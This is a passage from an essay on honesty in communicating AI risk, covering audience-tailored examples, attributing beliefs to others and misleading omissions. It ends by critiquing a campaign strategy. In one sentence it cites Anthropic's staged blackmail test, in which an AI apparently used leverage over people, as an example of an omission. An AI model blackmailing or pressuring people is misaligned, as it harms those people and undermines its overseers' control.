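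The researcher can also test whether the effect survives a counterargument. After the main questions, they can show half of each group a short counterargument, such as the point that developers can test and retrain their systems, and then ask about belief again.

### When tailoring becomes dishonest

Using the sheepdog example with one audience and the sugar example with another is no more deceptive than a doctor choosing different words for a child and a colleague. The speaker believes both examples and draws the same conclusion from them. If someone at the church asks whether the speaker thinks humans evolved, an honest speaker answers with a plain yes or no and explains that the argument about AI doesn't depend on it.

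Tailoring goes wrong when the versions can't all be true. A speaker might tell a secular audience that human desires were an accident nobody intended, and tell a church that God planned them, in support of the same warning. It would also be dishonest to tell engineers that training *may* produce unintended goals and tell everyone else that it almost certainly will. The speaker can check for these problems by imagining the engineers reading the church version. They might find it simple, but they should not find anything in it that the speaker would deny in front of them. The check is also useful because someone may well post both versions online.

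Speakers can honestly appeal to a belief they don't share if they attribute it to the people who hold it. An atheist can truthfully tell a congregation, "Your church teaches that people must answer for what they make," but can't honestly say, "God will hold us responsible." Similarly, a creationist who finds the natural selection analogy useful can introduce it with "according to biologists" without claiming to believe in evolution.

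Omissions are harder to judge, because a 70-word passage leaves out nearly everything. An omission is misleading if the missing fact would change a reasonable listener's conclusion. For example, describing Anthropic's blackmail test without saying that Anthropic staged it misleads the audience, even if every statement is true.

Trippenbach and colleagues propose a strategy that raises this problem on a larger scale. They want campaigners to lead with jobs and children, and expect the resulting public pressure to produce "policy demand" for measures against AI risks in general. They suggest that much of the public "may be constitutionally incapable" of engaging with existential risk. Leading with jobs is honest if the campaigner cares about jobs and the proposed law would help protect them. But if the law would mainly limit the training of very advanced models, a worker who signs a petition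 to save jobs has supported a law with a different purpose. The campaigner could avoid this by stating both reasons on the petition.
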